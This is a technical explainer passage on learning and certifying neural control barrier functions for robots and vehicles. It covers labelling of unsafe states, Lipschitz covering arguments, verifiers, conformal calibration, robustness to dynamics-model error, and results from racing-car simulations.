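When the log does cover the next states, repeated labelling corrects errors. It labels the state one step before a collision as unsafe, then the state one step before that, much as the backward recursion in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability expands the unsafe set.

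The familiarity test correctly labels the state at 30 m unsafe. But it also labels a state at 45 m and 20 m/s unsafe if nobody in the log braked there, although the car could stop with 5 m to spare. The test therefore produces fewer false-safe labels but more false-unsafe ones. Leaving such states unlabelled would avoid both errors, but step 4 doesn't allow it.

The test can also pass a state that is unlike anything in the log. Both scores come from classifiers trained to separate safe from unsafe states, so a state passes whenever both classify it as safe. As the paper writes the loss, the two classifiers have the same objective apart from a constant offset, so any disagreement between them may come only from their different starting weights. Step 5 also trains the rejection model on the new labels, so a wrong safe label can make neighbouring states look familiar.

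### Results in simulation and around pedestrians

Yu and colleagues first tested the method on avoiding fixed obstacles, using three models of vehicle motion and 100 random scenarios per evaluation. The baseline was a standard neural barrier function trained with the last states before each collision labelled unsafe. The baseline did worse when several controllers had produced the log, while the new method handled the mixture. Without the familiarity test, learning was noticeably slower, and h quickly overfitted to the few labelled states for a vehicle whose acceleration is controlled directly. These results support the argument for the test, but they don't show how many labels were wrong with or without it.

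They then drove a wheeled robot by hand around pedestrians for 40 minutes, including about 25 minutes of deliberate failures. The state had 11 variables, including each pedestrian's recent positions. In 30 test runs per method, the robot succeeded in 28 with the new method and 14 with the baseline. A simple controller that steers away from anything within 1.5 m succeeded in 24, and two standard navigation packages succeeded in 24 and 26.

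The advantage over the baseline is large, but over the better navigation package it is only two runs, which could easily be chance. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the new labels from that of the actor, and Yu and colleagues blame much of the baseline's trouble on its use of recorded controls. The experiment isn't a hard test of inertia either, because the robot's top speed was 0.22 m/s and it covered at most 30 cm during the nine unlabelled states.

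The danger came mainly from the pedestrians, and all the new method's failures involved pedestrian movements unlike those in the training data. During training, the pedestrians' next positions came from the recording, which assumes people would have walked the same way whatever the robot did.

### Separating sensor points with a support vector machine

The earlier *Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions Using a Supervised Machine Learning Approach* (Srinivasan, Dabholkar and colleagues, 2020) extends labels from points to a region without a dynamics model or repeated labelling. The labels come from a laser scanner. Each point where a beam hits an obstacle is labelled unsafe, and a point a fixed distance back along the same beam is labelled safe. A support vector machine, which finds the boundary that separates two classes with the widest margin, then turns these points into a smooth function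 h. The penalty is infinite for classifying an unsafe point as safe but finite for the opposite mistake, so when the points are hard to separate, the support vector machine classifies some safe points as unsafe.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that h is negative at every unsafe sample. They also prove that the robot never leaves the region where h ≥ 0, but this theorem assumes that the estimated unsafe region fully contains every real obstacle. They justify the assumption by arguing that the samples are dense. With the 0.08-degree scanner they mention, neighbouring beams are only about 1.4 cm apart at 10 m, but the proof doesn't rule out an error in the gaps between them.

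In simulation, the robot had to pass five obstacles from ten different starting points. A barrier trained on a complete map of the obstacles produced paths close to those from the true barrier, with an average correlation of 0.99. When the robot learned the barrier from its own scans as it moved, the correlation fell to 0.92, and the theorem no longer applied because the robot hadn't seen every obstacle.

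This robot sets its velocity directly, so geometric labels are enough. On the braking car, the same scanner would label every point in front of the wall as safe, whatever the car's speed, and the learned function would be close to h = d, which isn't a valid certificate.

### Lowering the barrier away from the data

Tabbara and Sibai start from a log in which most states already have labels. Their concern is that a safety filter changes the system's actions and can steer it into states that the log doesn't contain, where h may be wrongly high. They therefore add a term to the loss:

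w · average over safe states x of [ τ ln Σ exp( h(x⁺)/τ ) ]

The sum runs over the next states x⁺ that a learned dynamics model predicts for randomly chosen actions. The expression in brackets is a smooth version of the maximum of h over those states, τ sets the smoothness, and w is a weight. Minimising the term lowers h most at the predicted states where h is highest. The term only lowers h at these states, whereas Castañeda and colleagues' rare-action method labels such states unsafe. Where the log contains many safe states, the safe term can outweigh this one and keep h positive.

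In a navigation task from camera images, the extra term cut the collision rate from 14% to 1.3%, averaged over three reference controllers, and raised the success rate from 60% to 79%. For two simulated walking and swimming robots with a speed limit, Tabbara and Sibai report a cost in which 1 stands for 20 unsafe steps per run. Converted back to steps and averaged over five controllers, the results were:

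| Filter | Swimmer: unsafe steps | Hopper: unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 15 |
| Barrier without the extra term | 47 | 8 |
| Barrier with the extra term | 12 | 6 |
| All randomly reached states labelled unsafe | 138 | 20 |

The last row comes from an experiment in which they labelled as unsafe every state reached by a random action. This gave many nearby states conflicting labels, and the resulting filter was worse than no filter. A larger network didn't solve the problem. Lowering h gently therefore works much better than adding blanket unsafe labels, but the filtered robots still broke the speed limit several times per run.

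The term protects against gaps in the log but not against wrong labels. If a pre-collision window is too short, the training set still contains unsafe states from before the window that are labelled safe, and the safe term raises h at those states.

Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, deal with the window more directly by using no safe or unsafe labels at all. They need a known margin ℓ, such as the distance to an obstacle, and train h towards

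(1 − β)·ℓ(x) + β·min{ ℓ(x), h(x⁺) }

where x⁺ is now the next state in the recording and β is just below 1. A collision thus lowers the values of the states that led to it, however many there are. On its own, this would judge each state by what the recorded driver did next, so a driver who never braked would make even the state at 80 m look unsafe. Tayal and colleagues therefore penalise h more for being too low than for being too high. Where several recordings pass through similar states, h then leans towards the one that ended best. If no recording near 80 m shows the car braking, the false-unsafe value remains.

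On a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle, 98.3% of runs were safe with Tayal and colleagues' method, compared with 93.6% with Tabbara and Sibai's. When Tayal and colleagues instead trained the barrier with a learned dynamics model, the figure fell to 94.6%. They attribute the drop to predictions for actions the log doesn't support. Both methods still need recorded actions and a specified failure set. Vishwakarma and colleagues criticise these requirements in offline barrier training generally.

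None of these methods proves that the values or labels it assigns to unlabelled states are correct, or that the trained function satisfies the derivative condition between the training points. Yu and colleagues say that a complete guarantee isn't their aim. Tabbara and Sibai list the lack of one as a limitation, as do Tayal and colleagues. Qin and colleagues, who label each state by a vote among its neighbours, use the training loss only to find candidate functions, which they certify separately. This certification doesn't require every label to be correct, because a valid certificate excludes unsafe states even if they were labelled safe.

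## From labelled points to guarantees over whole regions

*Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) points out that a network can satisfy all the conditions on its training set and still violate them at the states in between. Ruling this out requires a limit on how much h can change between neighbouring samples.

### The covering argument

Let R be a region where h should be negative, such as the shell of "unsafe" states around a set of demonstrations. Suppose three things:

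- The samples form an ε-net of R, meaning that every state in R lies within a distance ε of some sample.
- h has Lipschitz constant L, so its values at two states differ by at most L times the distance between them.
- h is at most −m₂ at every sample, where m₂ is the margin in the unsafe term of the training loss.

Now take any state x in R and a sample xᵢ within ε of it. Then

h(x) ≤ h(xᵢ) + L·‖x − xᵢ‖ ≤ −m₂ + Lε

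If Lε < m₂, the right side is negative, so h is negative throughout R, since x could be any state in R. The same argument works for safe states with the signs reversed. If h is at least m₁ at every point of an ε-net and Lε ≤ m₁, then h is non-negative throughout the region.

For the braking car, h = d − v²/(2a) changes by 1 per metre of distance and, at 30 m/s, by 6 per m/s of speed. If 1 m and 1 m/s count as equal distances, L is √(1 + 36) ≈ 6.1 for speeds up to 30 m/s. So if h = −3 at a sample, h is negative at every state within 0.49 of it.

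Multiplying h by ten wouldn't extend this radius, because the margin and the Lipschitz constant would both grow tenfold. Only their ratio matters.

### The same argument for the derivative condition

For a sample xᵢ with recorded control uᵢ, let

q(x) = ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)uᵢ) + α(h(x))

The derivative condition holds at x if q(x) ≥ 0, because uᵢ is then an admissible control that satisfies it. Robey and colleagues keep uᵢ fixed over the ball of radius ε around xᵢ. If q is at least m₃ at the sample and has Lipschitz constant L_q, then q(x) ≥ m₃ − L_q·ε everywhere in the ball. The condition therefore holds throughout the ball if L_q·ε ≤ m₃.

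L_q is harder to keep small than L, because moving x changes the gradient of h, the dynamics and α(h) all at once. By the product rule,

L_q ≤ L_∇·F + L·L_f + L_α·L

where F is the highest speed at which the state moves, and L_∇, L_f and L_α are the Lipschitz constants of ∇h, of the dynamics under a fixed control, and of α. A network that changes slowly but bends sharply has a small L and a large L_∇.

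The margin m₃ also excludes some valid certificates. On the edge of the car's viability kernel, full braking only just stops h from falling, so q is at most zero there and no positive margin is possible. The more cautious barrier d − v²/8 leaves slack because it assumes braking at 4 m/s², while the car can brake at 5. On the edge of its certified set, q can reach v/4, which is 5 at 20 m/s but still zero for a car at rest against the wall. Robey and colleagues note that smooth barriers are easier to learn for systems with more control authority.

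Their Theorem 3.4 combines these arguments. D is the region around the demonstrated states and N is the shell around D. The demonstrated states form an ε-net of D by construction, and the generated unsafe points must form an ε̄-net of N. D must also lie outside the failure set. The theorem then requires that

- h ≤ −m₂ at every unsafe point, with Lε̄ < m₂;
- h ≥ m₁ at every demonstrated state that has a safe label, with Lε ≤ m₁;
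- q ≥ m₃ at every demonstrated state, with L_q·ε ≤ m₃.

If all three hold, h is a valid control barrier function on D. Its certified set lies inside D and contains the ball of radius ε around every state with a safe label. (The paper calls the margins γ_safe, γ_unsafe and γ_dyn.)

This guarantee covers all states in D, but it assumes the labels are correct. If a wall is a metre closer than the map shows, every inequality can still hold even though the certified set includes states inside the wall. The verifiers and statistical checks described below can't detect such an error, because they compare h with the same labels or map.

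### Why safe and unsafe points need a gap between them

If every demonstrated state had a safe label, the covering argument would require h to be non-negative on all of D and negative on all of N. But D and N share a boundary and h is continuous, so h would have to be both non-negative and negative there, which is impossible for a network of any size.

Keeping safe and unsafe samples at least (m₁ + m₂)/L apart avoids this conflict, because h can then fall from m₁ to −m₂ without exceeding its Lipschitz constant. Demonstrated states that lose their safe labels under this rule form an unlabelled buffer.

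The covering conditions require m₁/L ≥ ε and m₂/L > ε̄, so the buffer is always wider than ε + ε̄. Sample density therefore limits how precisely the method can place the edge of the certified set.

In Robey and colleagues' two-variable experiment, the expert circles the origin. The unsafe points have an ε̄ of 0.0333 and a margin of 0.3, so L must be below about 9. The demonstrated states have an ε of 0.01666 and a margin of 0.1, so L can be at most 6.

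The outermost demonstrated states lie at radius 0.467, 0.033 from the unsafe points at radius 0.5. If these states were labelled safe, h would have to fall by 0.4 over that distance, which requires L to be at least 12 and breaks both limits. If only the three circles are labelled safe, the gap is 0.167 and the required slope is 2.4, so a Lipschitz constant between 2.4 and 6 meets every requirement on the values of h.

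The derivative condition leaves less room because its margin is only 0.01. At a sample that barely meets it, L_q can be at most 0.6. Robey and colleagues check each sample separately, using the value of q there, so L_q can be as large as 6 where q is 0.1. Every sample passed. However, they took the size of the gradient at the sample as the local Lipschitz constant, whereas the proof requires the largest gradient anywhere in the surrounding ball. The check is therefore an estimate, though the difference is probably slight in balls this small.

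### How many points a region needs

At a spacing of 0.0333, covering the range from −1 to 1 takes 60 points per axis, or 3,600 points in two dimensions, 216,000 in three and about 47 billion in six. At a million evaluations a second, checking every point would take 13 hours in six dimensions and more than five years in eight.

Even 47 billion points are not quite enough, because the centre of a six-dimensional grid cell is 0.041 from the nearest corner, which is more than 0.0333. Bringing every state within 0.0333 of a grid point takes 74 points per axis, or 164 billion in total. Halving the ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant multiplies the count by 64.

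One way to use fewer points is to sample densely only near the edge of the certified set, since the system has to cross that edge to leave. On the grid with 60 points per axis, the outer surface has 236 points in two dimensions, about a fifteenth of the total, but 8.6 billion in six dimensions, about a fifth of the total. Sampling this way can also miss a separate region where h is positive, and a safety filter with a fixed α needs the derivative condition to hold throughout the certified set, not only near its edge.

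Some systems have a structure that avoids the exponential growth. A car that can stop from 45 m at 20 m/s can also stop from any greater distance or any lower speed, so one correct safe label covers all of those states without a Lipschitz constant. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) applies this idea to monotone systems, in which a larger state or input always leads to a larger next state. It also requires that any state larger than a failure state is itself a failure. If the certificate is monotone too, the worst state in each cell is at one corner, so checking that corner is enough for the whole cell.

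Under mild assumptions about how the cells divide the space, the number of simulator runs then grows only in proportion to the number of state variables. Alavi and colleagues certified an oscillator network with 13,659 state variables. A drone that must avoid a pillar in the middle of a room doesn't fit this pattern directly, because moving further in the same direction eventually takes it past the pillar.

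### Bounding the Lipschitz constant

The covering argument requires an upper bound on L. Feed-forward networks built from standard layers other than attention have a finite Lipschitz constant, but *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes that ordinary training leaves its value unknown. Computing it exactly is intractable for large networks. Multiplying the norms of the weight matrices gives an easy upper bound, but Robey and colleagues describe it as quite loose.

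A loose bound increases the number of samples needed. If a network's true Lipschitz constant is 9 but the product of the norms gives a bound of 27, the samples must be three times closer together. That takes 9 times as many samples in two dimensions and 729 times as many in six.

More accurate methods exist for L, but in 2020 Robey and colleagues knew of no general way to bound the gradient's Lipschitz constant except by sampling. An estimate from samples can miss where the gradient changes fastest and come out too low, which would invalidate the guarantee. Robey and colleagues therefore train first, then estimate the constants, and adjust the margins and retrain if the conditions fail.

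The alternative is to limit the constants during training. *Learning a Formally Verified Control Barrier Function in Stochastic Environment* (Tayal, Zhang et al., 2024) enforces bounds on the network and on its first and second derivatives, so a finite set of points is enough and no separate verification step is needed. It reports larger safe regions than the baselines on an inverted pendulum and a driving task. A low limit on L permits sparser samples but widens the buffer, and a network that can change only slowly may not be able to fit a complicated boundary.

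Limiting the network doesn't limit the dynamics, which also affect L_q. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), which covers a related certificate for stability, therefore describes its guarantee as exactly as strong as the bound on the model's error.

### Verifying cells and adding counterexamples

A single Lipschitz constant describes the steepest place in a region, so it overstates the change almost everywhere else. Verifiers reduce this waste by computing separate bounds for each small cell. The method in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* divides the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. For each simplex, the program does the following:

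1. It computes linear functions that lie above and below h, its gradient and the dynamics throughout the simplex.
2. It combines them into upper and lower bounds on the derivative condition.
3. If the bounds prove that the conditions hold everywhere in the simplex, it accepts the simplex.
4. If they prove a violation, it returns a counterexample.
5. Otherwise, it splits the simplex along its longest edge and repeats the process on both halves.

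The mesh is finest where h or the slack in the derivative condition is close to zero, and coarse elsewhere. On six benchmarks, the method proved the conditions for all states. The quickest benchmark took 1,432 regions and 1.7 seconds, and the slowest took about three million regions and 36 minutes on an old graphics card. An exact logic-based solver took over ten minutes on the quickest benchmark.

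The training loss can also include such bounds. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) does this for systems with random disturbances, where the certificate bounds the probability of reaching a goal before failing. The loss adds up the worst possible violation in each cell, so a loss of zero proves that the conditions hold at all states. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) also stops training when a loss computed over whole sets reaches zero. To limit the number of cells, Kong and colleagues split only those with the largest violations and later merge neighbouring cells, but the approach is still practical only up to about five state variables.

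When a verifier finds a counterexample, the usual response is to add it to the training set, retrain and verify again. This puts new points where the current function is wrong instead of spreading them evenly. But fixing one violation can create another, and *Verification-Aided Learning of Neural Network Barrier Functions with Termination Guarantees* (Chen, Molu and Fazlyab, 2024) points out that the loop may never end.

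Chen and colleagues address this by training the whole network once and then adjusting only its last layer. With the earlier layers fixed, the barrier's value and each condition at a given state are linear in the last layer's weights. Every counterexample therefore rules out all the weights on one side of a plane. If each new candidate lies near the centre of the remaining weights, every counterexample removes a substantial part of them. They prove that this finds a valid last layer in finitely many rounds, if one exists. If the conditions collected so far contradict each other, no last layer can work, and the earlier layers need retraining.

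The proof applies to a system whose controller is already fixed. For a control barrier function, the derivative condition only has to hold for some control at each state, and this free choice of control means the condition is no longer linear in the weights. Robey and colleagues fix a control at each state, which makes the condition linear again when α is linear but can exclude valid functions.

How a counterexample should enter the loss depends on which condition it violates. If h is positive at a state in the failure set, the state is labelled unsafe. If the derivative condition fails at a state outside the failure set, the violation doesn't show whether the state is viable, because h may have the wrong shape there. Adding the state only to the derivative term avoids guessing a label, and simulating emergency manoeuvres from the state could provide one.

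### Conformal calibration

Instead of bounding h between samples, conformal calibration tests it on held-out states. Each state gets a score that is positive when h violates a condition, such as −h(x) for a state labelled safe or h(x) for one labelled unsafe. Let s₁, …, sₙ be the scores of n held-out states, and let ŝ be the k-th smallest of them, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − p)⌉

and p is the acceptable probability of error, large enough that k is at most n. The conformal lemma states that the score of a new state is at most ŝ with probability at least 1 − p, provided that the new score is exchangeable with the held-out ones. Exchangeable means that every ordering of the n + 1 scores is equally likely, as it is when all the states are independent draws from the same distribution.

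The guarantee holds because the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. It is therefore among the k smallest with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − p. Ties can only raise this probability. With 99 held-out states and p = 5%, ŝ is the 95th smallest score. If ŝ is zero or less, a random new state satisfies the condition with probability at least 95%.

This probability is an average over possible held-out sets, so an unlucky set could give a misleading threshold. *CPED-NCBFs* (MS, Dsouza and Prakash, 2025) therefore uses a stronger guarantee that, with a chosen confidence, most states satisfy the condition. The simplest case sets ŝ to the largest held-out score. If more than 1% of states score higher than ŝ, then all n held-out states must have come from the other 99%, which has a probability of at most 0.99ⁿ. With 688 held-out states, that is 0.1%, regardless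 of the number of state variables.

MS and colleagues build safe and unsafe sets from demonstrations as Robey and colleagues do. They first train h with all margins at zero, then compute one threshold each for the safe labels, the unsafe labels and the derivative condition. If a threshold is positive, they use it as the new margin and retrain. They state their guarantee for all three conditions jointly, but with the confidence that their formula gives for each condition separately. The three probabilities of error can add up, so the joint confidence may be lower than stated. The final check must also use fresh states, because the scores of held-out states that have influenced the margins are no longer exchangeable with those of new states.

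The calibrated margins helped most when data were scarce. For a simulated robot that drives forwards and turns, calibrated margins kept 98.8% of runs safe with 1,000 training samples, compared with 90.5% for fixed margins. With 10,000 samples, fixed margins did slightly better (99.7% against 99.4%), but that difference is too small to mean much in a test of 100 runs.

A guarantee for a randomly drawn state may not hold for the states that a moving system visits. In the rectangle of car states with distances from 0 to 100 m and speeds from 0 to 30 m/s, a strip 1 m wide along the whole edge of the certified set fills exactly 1% of the area. The derivative condition could fail everywhere in that strip and still hold for 99% of states drawn at random. But the safety filter has to work in that strip, and any car that drives out of the certified set towards the wall passes through it. The states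 that a filtered car visits are not random draws, so they are not exchangeable with the held-out ones. The same caution applies to a filter that uses a conformal threshold and works from camera images.

Kong and colleagues offer a similar guarantee for systems too large to divide into cells. They train only the last layer on random samples, which reduces the problem to a linear program, and prove with high confidence that the conditions hold everywhere except possibly in a small region. The method worked for systems with ten state variables.

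*Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) combines random sampling with the covering argument. Its error bound has a statistical part that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N samples, and a geometric part equal to the Lipschitz constant times the spacing. The statistical part doesn't depend on the dimension, but the number of points needed to reduce the geometric part still grows exponentially with it.

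Testing can't remove the need for assumptions about the system. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) describes its score on sampled states as a statistical argument for safety, not a proof, and argues that a proof is impossible if nothing is known about the dynamics. Alavi and colleagues prove safety using only simulator runs, but their proof depends on the assumption that the system is monotone.

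### Almost-barrier functions

Qin and colleagues accept that part of the boundary may fail the check, and measure how large that part is. They call h an ε-barrier function, where ε is now a fraction and not a distance, if it meets three conditions:

- h is non-negative at every safe state.
- h is negative at every unsafe state.
- h increases as the system moves, at every state where h = 0 except on a part that makes up at most a fraction ε of the boundary's area.

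To find that part, they divide the space around the boundary into cells and bound the rate of change of h in each cell that h = 0 might cross. Cells that fail become new training examples. For a simple car model with three state variables, 50 rounds of retraining left 99.05% of the boundary certified. The counterexamples made a large difference for a model with sideways slip, which started with violations on more than half of its boundary and reached 86.4% certified after 440 rounds. A realistic racing simulator reached 91.14% after 587 rounds, which took over seven hours at about 45 seconds a round.

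These percentages aren't strictly proven, because the method uses a few simulated steps to estimate how the dynamics vary within each cell. The barriers for the slip model and the racing simulator use only two variables, so the method also has to take the values of the other variables from the nearest recorded state.

The guarantee covers most of the boundary, but not necessarily most runs. Qin and colleagues say that an almost-barrier function no longer implies safety, because the system can leave through a "leaking" part of the boundary. If the controller tends to steer towards a leak, many runs can leave through it even if it is small. For the braking car, a leak between 19 and 21 m/s would be a small fraction of the boundary's length, but a driver who always approaches at 20 m/s would meet it every time.

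Qin and colleagues propose using the known leaks to warn a human driver. They compute the states inside the boundary from which the car could reach a leak within 50 time steps on the most sharply curved road, and would alert the driver when the car enters one of those states.

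## Labels under errors in the dynamics model and the sensors

Denser samples and stricter checks don't help if the dynamics model behind the labels is wrong. Suppose the model lets the car in front of the wall brake at 5 m/s², but worn brakes limit the real car to 4 m/s². Stopping from 20 m/s then takes 50 m instead of 40 m. The state at 45 m and 20 m/s gets a safe label, but a car that brakes fully from there hits the wall at about 6.3 m/s. A verifier doesn't detect the error, because it checks the derivative condition with the same model.

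A test drive may not reveal the error either. Suppose a safety filter uses the wrong barrier, h = d − v²/10, and the driver approaches the wall from far away at a steady 20 m/s. With γ = 0.5 per second, the filter never commands more than about 3.7 m/s² of braking, which the worn brakes can deliver, so the car stops in time. With γ = 1 per second, the filter starts braking later, 60 m from the wall. Its command first exceeds the worn brakes' limit of 4 m/s² when the car is 26 m from the wall and moving at 15 m/s, and the car hits the wall at 4.6 m/s.

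### Labels that hold for every plausible model

If the designer doesn't know the exact dynamics but can list the models that might be true, called the uncertainty set, a robust label naturally replaces the viability label. A state is robustly safe if a single control strategy avoids failure from it under every model in the set. For brakes that might deliver 4 to 6 m/s², full braking is the best response in every case, so the label depends only on the weakest brakes. At 20 m/s, the boundary is at 50 m, the stopping distance at 4 m/s².

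A state is robustly safe only if a single strategy keeps the system safe under every possible model. Suppose a car is approaching an obstacle with ice on one side, and the driver can't tell which side until the car is on the ice. The car avoids the obstacle only if it swerves to the side without ice. Labeling the state under each model separately gives "safe" both times, but neither direction works in both cases. The robust label is therefore "unsafe", unless the driver can find out where the ice is before having to choose.

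With a library M of emergency manoeuvres, this means taking the worst model before the best manoeuvre:

max over μ in M of ( min over θ in Θ of c_μ,θ(x) )

Here Θ is the uncertainty set and c_μ,θ(x) is the smallest margin when the system follows manoeuvre μ under model θ. A program can simulate only finitely many models, so it may miss the worst one and produce a false-safe label. The worst case may lie inside a parameter's range instead of at either end. For example, stronger brakes shorten the stopping distance on a dry road, but they can make a car spin if its grip is uneven.

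The grid solver for Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can treat model error as a worst-case disturbance, the way it would treat wind. This is more cautious than necessary if the error is constant, as with worn brakes, because the solver assumes that a disturbance can change from moment to moment.

Robust safe labels are correct whenever the true model is in the uncertainty set. If the car brakes better than the worst case in that set, some safe states are labeled unsafe, as happens with any cautious estimate of its brakes.

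### The robust derivative condition

The certificate also has to satisfy its derivative condition under every plausible model. Lindemann and colleagues assume a nominal model, f̂ and ĝ, with known bounds on its errors:

‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖ ≤ Δ_F(x) and ‖ĝ(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ Δ_G(x)

The true rate of change of h is the rate that the model predicts minus the effect of the errors:

∇h·(f + gu) = ∇h·(f̂ + ĝu) − ∇h·( (f̂ − f) + (ĝ − g)u )

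An inner product can't exceed the product of the lengths of its two vectors, so the last term is at most ‖∇h‖(Δ_F + Δ_G‖u‖). The true system therefore satisfies the ordinary derivative condition whenever

∇h·(f̂ + ĝu) − ‖∇h‖(Δ_F + Δ_G‖u‖) ≥ −α(h)

This is the robust derivative condition, which reduces to the ordinary one when both error bounds are zero. The term with ‖u‖ makes the constraint nonlinear in u, but the filter's optimisation problem is still convex, so standard solvers can solve it quickly.

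The condition can fail for a valid barrier even when the error bounds are correct. Suppose the controller can request up to 5 m/s² of braking and the brakes deliver between 80% and 120% of the request, so Δ_G is 0.2 and Δ_F is zero. The barrier h = d − v²/8 is valid for all these cars, because even the weakest brakes can hold h constant. At 20 m/s on the edge of the certified set, a full braking request gives h a predicted rate of change of −20 + 25 = 5. The gradient has length √(1 + 25) ≈ 5.1, so the error term is 5.1 × 0.2 × 5 = 5.1. Subtracting it from the predicted rate gives −0.1, so the condition narrowly fails.

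It fails because the bound allows the error to point in any direction, including one where pressing the brake pedal directly moves the car towards the wall. Bounding each state variable's rate separately rules this out, and the result is then exactly zero.

Errors in g can also make the control useless. Each extra unit of control raises the predicted rate of h by at most ‖ĝᵀ∇h‖ and raises the error term by ‖∇h‖Δ_G. If the error term grows faster, no control input guarantees a higher rate of h than zero input does, because every nonzero input might push h in the wrong direction.

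### Enlarging the safe set from a small seed

Wide error bounds make the certified set small, but the system can collect data inside that set and use it to narrow the bounds. Gaussian-process regression suits this because it estimates an unknown function together with its own uncertainty. At each state x it gives a mean and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near the data and large far from it. One can then use βσ(x) as the error bound in the robust derivative condition, where β is a constant that sets the confidence level. The procedure is a loop:

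1. Start with a seed, a small set of states that a known controller can certainly keep safe.
2. Collect measurements inside the current safe set, preferably where σ is largest.
3. Update the Gaussian process, which narrows the error bounds near the new data.
4. Recompute the robustly safe set and return to step 2.

Suppose the car is on a test track that ends in a wall after 30 m, and the engineers know only that it can brake at 2 m/s² or more. It may then need 25 m to stop from 10 m/s and 36 m from 12 m/s, so they can't yet let it drive at 12 m/s. After some tests at up to 10 m/s, the model's lower bound on the braking deceleration might be 4.8 m/s² at those speeds and 3.5 m/s² between 10 and 12 m/s, where its predictions are less certain. Stopping from 12 m/s now takes at most about 17 m, with 6.3 m to slow to 10 m/s and another 10.4 m to stop. The car can therefore test its brakes at 12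 m/s, which allows a higher speed in the next round.

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017) uses a Lyapunov function as the certificate and proves that, with high probability, exploration in this kind of loop never leaves the region from which the system can recover. The method improved a neural-network controller for a simulated pendulum without letting the pendulum fall. *Safe Learning of Quadrotor Dynamics using Barrier Certificates* (Wang, Theodorou and Egerstedt, 2018) uses barrier certificates to let a quadrotor explore and enlarge its certified region. Lindemann and colleagues mention a method that uses Gaussian-process regression to estimate errors in the dynamics while a barrier-based controller runs.

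As long as the confidence bounds hold, new data can only turn false-unsafe labels into correct safe ones. But the bounds hold only if the true function is as smooth as assumed in the Gaussian process model. On a wet road, for example, a tyre can suddenly lose its grip above a certain speed. A model based on the assumption that braking changes gradually with speed would extend the good results from just below that speed to just above it and produce false-safe labels. The mistake would become apparent only when the car drove into the mislabelled region.

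Exploration can also stop early if measurements inside the safe set provide too little information about the states just outside it. The set then stops growing, no matter how much data the system collects.

### A racing car and the wrong vehicle model

The racing experiments by Vamsi and colleagues show how harmful an inaccurate model can be. A simulated car had to drive between obstacles on a track 50 m long and 4 m wide. Its barrier labels came from emergency manoeuvres in a learned model. Vamsi and colleagues fixed every parameter before generating 200 new layouts for the test. A sampling-based planner proposed the actions, and a run counted as unsafe if the car collided or left the track.

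One filter used an analytical barrier derived for a kinematic model, in which the car goes exactly where its wheels point. But the simulated car's tyres could slide, and its motor responded with a delay. The learned filter used a neural network fitted to that car's motion. It was also tested with a controller cloned from a planner on an empty track, instead of the live planner. The table gives the number of runs out of 200.

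| Method | Unsafe at 3.5 m/s | Finished at 3.5 m/s | Unsafe at 4 m/s | Finished at 4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, no filter | 1 | 172 | 12 | 168 |
| Planner, analytical filter | 58 | 122 | 70 | 55 |
| Planner, learned filter | 0 | 166 | 0 | 169 |
| Cloned controller, learned filter | 3 | 162 | 1 | 155 |

The analytical filter was unsafe in 29% of runs at the lower speed and 35% at the higher one. At 3.5 m/s the planner alone had one unsafe run, so adding a filter whose certificate didn't match the car was far worse than using no filter. Vamsi and colleagues attribute this to the dynamics model, which is very likely the main cause, but the comparison doesn't isolate it because the two filters also use different barriers.

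The learned filter with the planner had no unsafe runs in 200, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%. In nearly all the unfinished runs of the learned filter, the car stalled, typically in front of an obstacle.

After one second of simulated driving, the learned model's median position error was 8.5 cm. The filter relies even more on the model's estimate of how the control changes the motion, because that determines which way to steer. This estimate had nearly the right direction, with a median relative error of 8.4%.

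The filter keeps h above 0.2 instead of zero to allow for the barrier network's errors in fitting the labels. On held-out states near obstacles, the filter accepted 1.70% of the unsafe states as safe with a threshold of zero, 0.076% with a threshold of 0.1, and none with 0.2. These held-out states get their labels from the same learned model, so the test can't show whether the margin also covers errors in the labels themselves.

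Vamsi and colleagues tested this by lowering the simulated car's friction coefficient, without retraining anything, on 16 of the layouts at 4 m/s. They had trained everything with a coefficient of 1.0.

| Friction coefficient | Unsafe, planner alone | Unsafe, with filter | Finished, planner alone | Finished, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 11 |

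The filter kept most of its advantage even though some of its labels must have been wrong. Stopping from 4 m/s takes at least 0.82 m at the original friction and 1.17 m at a friction coefficient of 0.70, so a car that could only brake could no longer stop in time from states up to 35 cm on the safe side of the labelled boundary. The filter may have kept its advantage partly because the planner rarely drives at the limit of grip. In the main tests, the planner requested more than 90% of the available grip on only 4% to 5% of steps.

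The filter also limits sideways acceleration to 80% of the assumed grip, or 0.8 g. A car can reach that with a friction coefficient of 0.85 but not with 0.70. The only unsafe run with the filter happened at 0.70, which fits this explanation, though a single run is weak evidence. With 16 layouts, the difference between the planner and the filter at 0.70 isn't statistically significant (p = 0.07).

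The quadratic program had a solution at every step of these tests, but only because the filter is allowed to relax the barrier constraints, though not the actuator limits, when it can't meet them. With the original friction, the filter relaxed a barrier constraint on 0.16% of steps (measured on the 12 layouts where the planner alone was unsafe), compared with 1.4% at a friction of 0.85 and 1.0% at 0.70. Such a rise could serve as a warning that the model no longer fits the car.

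At 6 m/s the method failed even with the correct friction. At that speed the front tyres reach their limit, steering harder no longer turns the car more, and the estimated effect of steering on the wall barrier changes sign. The filter then steers the car into the wall. For a simplified version of the filter, Vamsi and colleagues prove a bound on how far errors in the learned networks can shift its output. Part of the bound is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the control's influence on the barrier, so halving that influence makes this part sixteen times larger.

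### Errors in the measured state

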